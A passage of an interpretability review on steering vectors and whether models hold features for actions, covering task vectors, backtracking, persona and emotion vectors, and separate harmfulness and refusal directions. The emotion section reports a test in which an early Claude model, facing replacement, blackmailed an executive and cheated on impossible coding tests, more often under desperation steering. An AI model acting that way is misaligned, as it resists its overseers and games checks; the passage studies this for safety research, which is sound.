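To find out which attention heads carry the task, Todd and colleagues shuffled the answers in the examples so that they no longer demonstrated anything. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on correct examples:

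effect of a head = P(right answer | shuffled, head replaced) − P(right answer | shuffled)

Only a few heads had a large effect. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, Todd and colleagues took the ten strongest and added up their average outputs for a task. The sum is the task's function vector.

In the main tests, the researchers added the vector only at the last token of the prompt. When the prompt contained no examples, this raised GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5 to 57.5 percent, and Llama 2 70B's from 8.2 to 83.8 percent. These figures cover only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples. Later layers must turn the vector into an answer that fits the question, because the vector does not promote the answer directly. The antonym vector mainly promoted words such as "lesser", "counterpart" and "negate". Another vector, built to promote the same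 top 100 tokens, reached 4.8 percent on antonyms, compared with 48.2 percent for the original.

Adding a function vector at one position causes a recognisable behaviour. Most of the answers are single words, however, so these are very short actions. In a separate test on ordinary sentences, the vector for translating English into French sometimes made the model translate the rest of the sentence. But Todd and colleagues added the vector at every new token in that test, so the result doesn't show that adding it once has a lasting effect.

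In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested a single intervention on longer answers. They copied the activity at the colon just before the answer in a prompt with examples, and used it to replace the activity at the same point in a prompt without examples. They used three sizes of Gemma 3, and the main results also held in Qwen3. The tasks included giving three antonyms in a row, performing operations on a whole list, and doing a different task on each item.

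For some repeated tasks and list tasks, the single change worked for the entire answer. For others, accuracy dropped after the first item. When each item required a different task, the change restored only the first task. The vectors for the later tasks seemed to form at the commas, just before the model needed them. But making changes only at the commas didn't restore those tasks either.

This is some of the best evidence that a single position can govern a longer action, but the text the model had already written may have contributed. Once the model has written "cold" for "hot", its answer is an example of the task, and that example could lead it to continue with antonyms. The effect stopped in mixed lists, where the first answer doesn't show what the next task is. Li and colleagues didn't hold the first answer fixed to measure how much it contributed.

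They also trained probes to identify the task from activity at other tokens. The probes were nearly always right, even at tokens whose activity had almost no effect when transferred to another prompt. The model seems to keep information about the task throughout the prompt, but only when an answer is due does it convert that information into a form that drives behaviour. Someone monitoring the model with a probe would detect the task long before the model was about to carry it out.

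Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found a related division between attention heads. They chose one set of heads by their effect on the answer, as Todd and colleagues had. They chose a second set whose outputs were similar whenever the relation was the same, whether the prompt was in English, another language or multiple-choice form. The sum of the second set's outputs is a concept vector. Across seven relations and four models, at most four of the top 20 heads in one set were also in the top 20 of the other.

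The vectors also steered differently. Opiełka and colleagues added them to English prompts that mixed antonyms with French translation. For the word "salty", these were the tokens whose probability rose most in Llama 3.1 70B, depending on where the antonym vector came from:

| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English examples | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
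| French examples | "su", part of a French antonym, +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple-choice examples | an opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The function vector encodes the form of the answer as well as the relation between two words. This makes it more like an action, because it specifies what to write. The concept vector is closer to a representation of the relation, but it also changed the answer. Across all the tests, the concept vector was usually weaker than the function vector when the formats matched and more reliable when they didn't. Representing a task and performing it therefore differ in degree, at least for the next token, which is all this experiment measured.

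*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested whether a model quickly converts an added vector into a state of its own, which would let the effect last after the vector is removed. The test added a task vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later layer in the same run. In all 14 cases, seven in a Qwen model and seven in a Llama model, the subtraction removed the effect on the task unless it came late in the network, so the layers in between had not started a process that could continue without the vector.

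### Backtracking in written reasoning

Backtracking, in which a reasoning model switches to a new approach, is a better example of a longer action because it takes several tokens and then ends.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, looked for directions for reasoning steps such as backtracking, expressing uncertainty and testing an example. They used smaller models trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They collected reasoning on 500 tasks and had GPT-4o label the passages that showed each step. To get a vector for each step, they averaged the model's activity over the labelled passages and the token just before each one, then subtracted the overall average. In all three models tested, adding a step's vector made that step more common on 50 new tasks, and subtracting it made the step rarer.

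Their average mixes the moment before backtracking with the backtracking itself, so the vector could partly represent words such as "Wait" that are already in the text. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the most effective vectors came from 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking, usually around the start of the previous sentence. The early vector didn't directly promote "wait" or "but", so it affected the behaviour through later layers.

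Ward and colleagues then computed a vector from the base model, the version without training in reasoning, while it read the same texts. Its cosine similarity to the reasoning model's vector was about 0.74 (1 would mean the same direction). It made the reasoning model backtrack as reliably as that model's own vector did, but neither vector made the base model backtrack. Training in reasoning seems to have made an existing direction cause backtracking.

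It is less clear what the direction represents. Ward and colleagues suspect it is a more abstract concept that the two models use differently. It might be something like doubt about the current step, in which case the reasoning model has learned to respond to doubt by backtracking. The direction would then be an input to the decision to backtrack, not the decision itself. It was also active in much of the text, sometimes with no backtracking nearby, and backtracking sometimes occurred without it. Ward and colleagues conclude that the direction is one of several contributors to backtracking.

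The experiments also don't show how long the direction's effect lasts. Ward and colleagues steered throughout the reasoning and measured the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm". Random noise also raised this share, but much less than the direction did. To show that the direction triggers a complete action, a researcher would have to add it once and check whether the model abandons its approach about ten tokens later.

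### Character traits

Traits such as sycophancy are the clearest examples of standing dispositions. The usual method, persona vectors, comes from Chen and colleagues (2025). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method automatically produces a vector from only a plain-language description of a trait. Developers can use the vector to monitor or suppress the trait.

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) applied the method to 53 traits in open models, with 40 questions for each. The models answered under instructions either to show the trait or not to show it. The vector for a trait is the difference in activity between the two sets of answers, averaged over all the tokens of each answer.

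Such an average doesn't separate causes of the trait from reactions to it. By the middle of a sarcastic answer, the context includes several of the model's own sarcastic sentences, so any feature that detects sarcasm contributes to the vector. A persona vector could therefore be active mainly because the trait is already in the text. It would count as preparation for a reply only if it were active before the first output token and its activity at that point predicted the trait in the reply.

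Even a trait vector that shaped a whole response would not represent an action. *Persona Matters* (2026) steered models with trait vectors in two tasks, writing short answers to questions and grading students' answers. Each task has its own goal, but a trait has none and can affect both. Traits can also operate together, as when a model is cautious and friendly in the same sentence, whereas actions often have to happen one at a time, as with accepting and refusing a request.

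### Emotion concepts

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, measured activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its first output token. They had the model write stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activity over the stories for that emotion, starting from the 50th token, and subtracted the average for all emotions. They also removed directions that were prominent in neutral text. They do not claim that the model feels anything.

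Emotion activity at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply, matches emotion activity in the reply more closely than activity at the end of the user's message does. Sofroniew and colleagues tested eight conversations in which the user's emotion differed from the one that would suit the reply. One user, for instance, was cheerful about putting all their retirement savings into a new cryptocurrency. The researchers let the model write 20 tokens of each reply. Emotion activity in those tokens had a correlation of 0.87 with activity at the colon and 0.59 with activity at the punctuation ending the user's message. Activity at the colon was barely correlated with activity at that punctuation, at 0.11.

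So the model represents the emotional tone of its reply before it starts writing, and this representation doesn't just reflect the user's tone. But the sample was small, and a correlation doesn't show that the activity at the colon causes the reply's tone. The model could instead recompute the tone from the conversation at each new token.

Sofroniew and colleagues found no activity that tracked a character's emotion throughout a text. The emotion vectors followed whichever emotion was relevant to the current or coming phrase, and when a text mentioned a person again, the vector for that person's emotion became active again. The researchers also trained a classifier to find a lasting emotional state, including in dialogues where a character hid the emotion or talked about something else. It did well on similar dialogues, but on ordinary documents its responses were weak and occurred on text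 with little emotional content. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that a consistent tone may come from repeated activation, perhaps with attention retrieving the emotion from earlier positions. If so, a disposition may last for a whole conversation without any feature staying active.

One experiment does show a stored effect. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between two activities, such as formatting data and being trusted with something important. They steered only on the tokens that described certain activities, and they fixed the start of the reply. Adding a "blissful" vector raised the model's preference for those activities by an average of 212 points on Elo, the rating scale used in chess. A "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. Attention must have carried the effect to the answer, because the text was the same with and without steering. But the answer was a single letter,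 and the steering probably changed how the model represented the activities rather than what it was preparing to do.

Steering had large effects on longer behaviour. In one test, an AI assistant learns from company emails that a new system will replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22 percent of trials. Moderate steering towards desperation raised this to 72 percent, and the same amount of steering towards calm reduced it to zero. In another test, the model had to write code that would pass impossible tests. It cheated about 5 percent of the time with strong steering away from desperation and about 70 percent with strong steering towards it.

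These are recognisable behaviours that last for many tokens, but the researchers steered throughout each test, so the objection about repeated pushes fully applies. The results also suggest a disposition, because the same desperation vector led to blackmail in one situation and cheating in the other. Strong steering towards anger made the model reveal the affair to the whole company, so it could no longer use the affair for blackmail. The emotion made some actions more likely, and the situation determined which ones were available. This fits the earlier finding that a feature for acting on desperation had a different effect from features for discussing it, since neither kind specifies what the model will do.

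Emotion vectors are also evidence against a separate class of output features. Sofroniew and colleagues describe a shift from "sensory" representations in the early-middle layers to "action" representations in later layers, which reflect the emotion relevant to the coming words. But the directions for an emotion are much the same whether the Assistant or the user expresses it, so the model seems to use one set of directions for whoever is speaking.

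### Harm and refusal

A model usually refuses requests it recognises as harmful, so recognising harm is easy to confuse with refusing. Harmfulness is a property of the input, while refusal is an action the model takes. If a model had only one direction for both, that would be strong evidence against separate action features.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. A model can comply with a request it represents as harmful, or refuse one it represents as harmless. Steering along either direction could make the model refuse a harmless request. To tell the directions apart, Zhao and colleagues added a question about whether the request could cause harm. Steering towards harmfulness tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", as if the model now judged the request to be harmful, whereas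 steering towards refusal generally left the answer at "No".

The harmfulness result is more convincing than the refusal result. The harmfulness direction normally leads to refusals, but here it produced an affirmative answer, so it can't simply promote words of refusal. The refusal result is harder to interpret because "No" is a typical word of refusal. The model's judgment may have stayed the same, or the steering may have pushed it towards "No" regardless.

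A reader made a similar point in a comment on the team's blog post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, arguing that a true refusal means declining to answer. The team replied that the direction may work in a shallower way, by directly producing the words that models learn to use when they refuse. They left open whether models represent the general idea of declining. If the direction only promotes openings such as "Sorry", the model then continues the refusal from those words, as in the invented example of the shop's apology. If the direction represents declining, it should work even when the model can't use the usual words.

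The separation also holds in a newer reasoning model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that the harmfulness and refusal directions in GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, have a cosine similarity of only 0.16 (0 would mean a right angle). But the link between harmfulness and refusal varied across the paper's four models. Refusal depended on harmfulness in two of them, with causal evidence for one and a correlation for the other. In the third it depended on moral content more broadly, and the result for the fourth was unclear. The models also differed in when they committed to refusing and whether that decision could still be reversed. A monitor that used harmfulness to predict refusal would therefore work better on some models than on others.

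Steering changes behaviour along all of these directions. The experiments differ in how far they meet the other requirements for an action feature:

| Direction | Before the behaviour starts | Effect of a change at one position | Does the behaviour finish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Active just before the answer | Whole answer in some repeated tasks, first item only in mixed ones | Yes |
| Backtracking | Present 8 to 13 tokens earlier, but also active elsewhere | Not tested | Yes |
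| Character trait | Vector comes from the reply itself | Not tested | No |
| Emotion | Activity at the colon predicts the reply's tone | Not tested on a whole reply | No |
| Refusal | Distinct from harmfulness in the prompt | Not separated from the effect of the opening words | Yes |

Refusal comes closest to the strong form of the hypothesis, because the model has a separate direction for the input concept that usually triggers it. To meet the strong form, the refusal direction would also have to be inactive when the model reads someone else's refusal. Otherwise it would be a shared feature, like those for emotions. To test for a lasting action, a researcher could steer a harmless request towards refusal at the last prompt position only, then make the response begin with a neutral opening such as "Thank you for your question". If the model still declined, the effect could not have come from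 a stock refusal phrase at the start.
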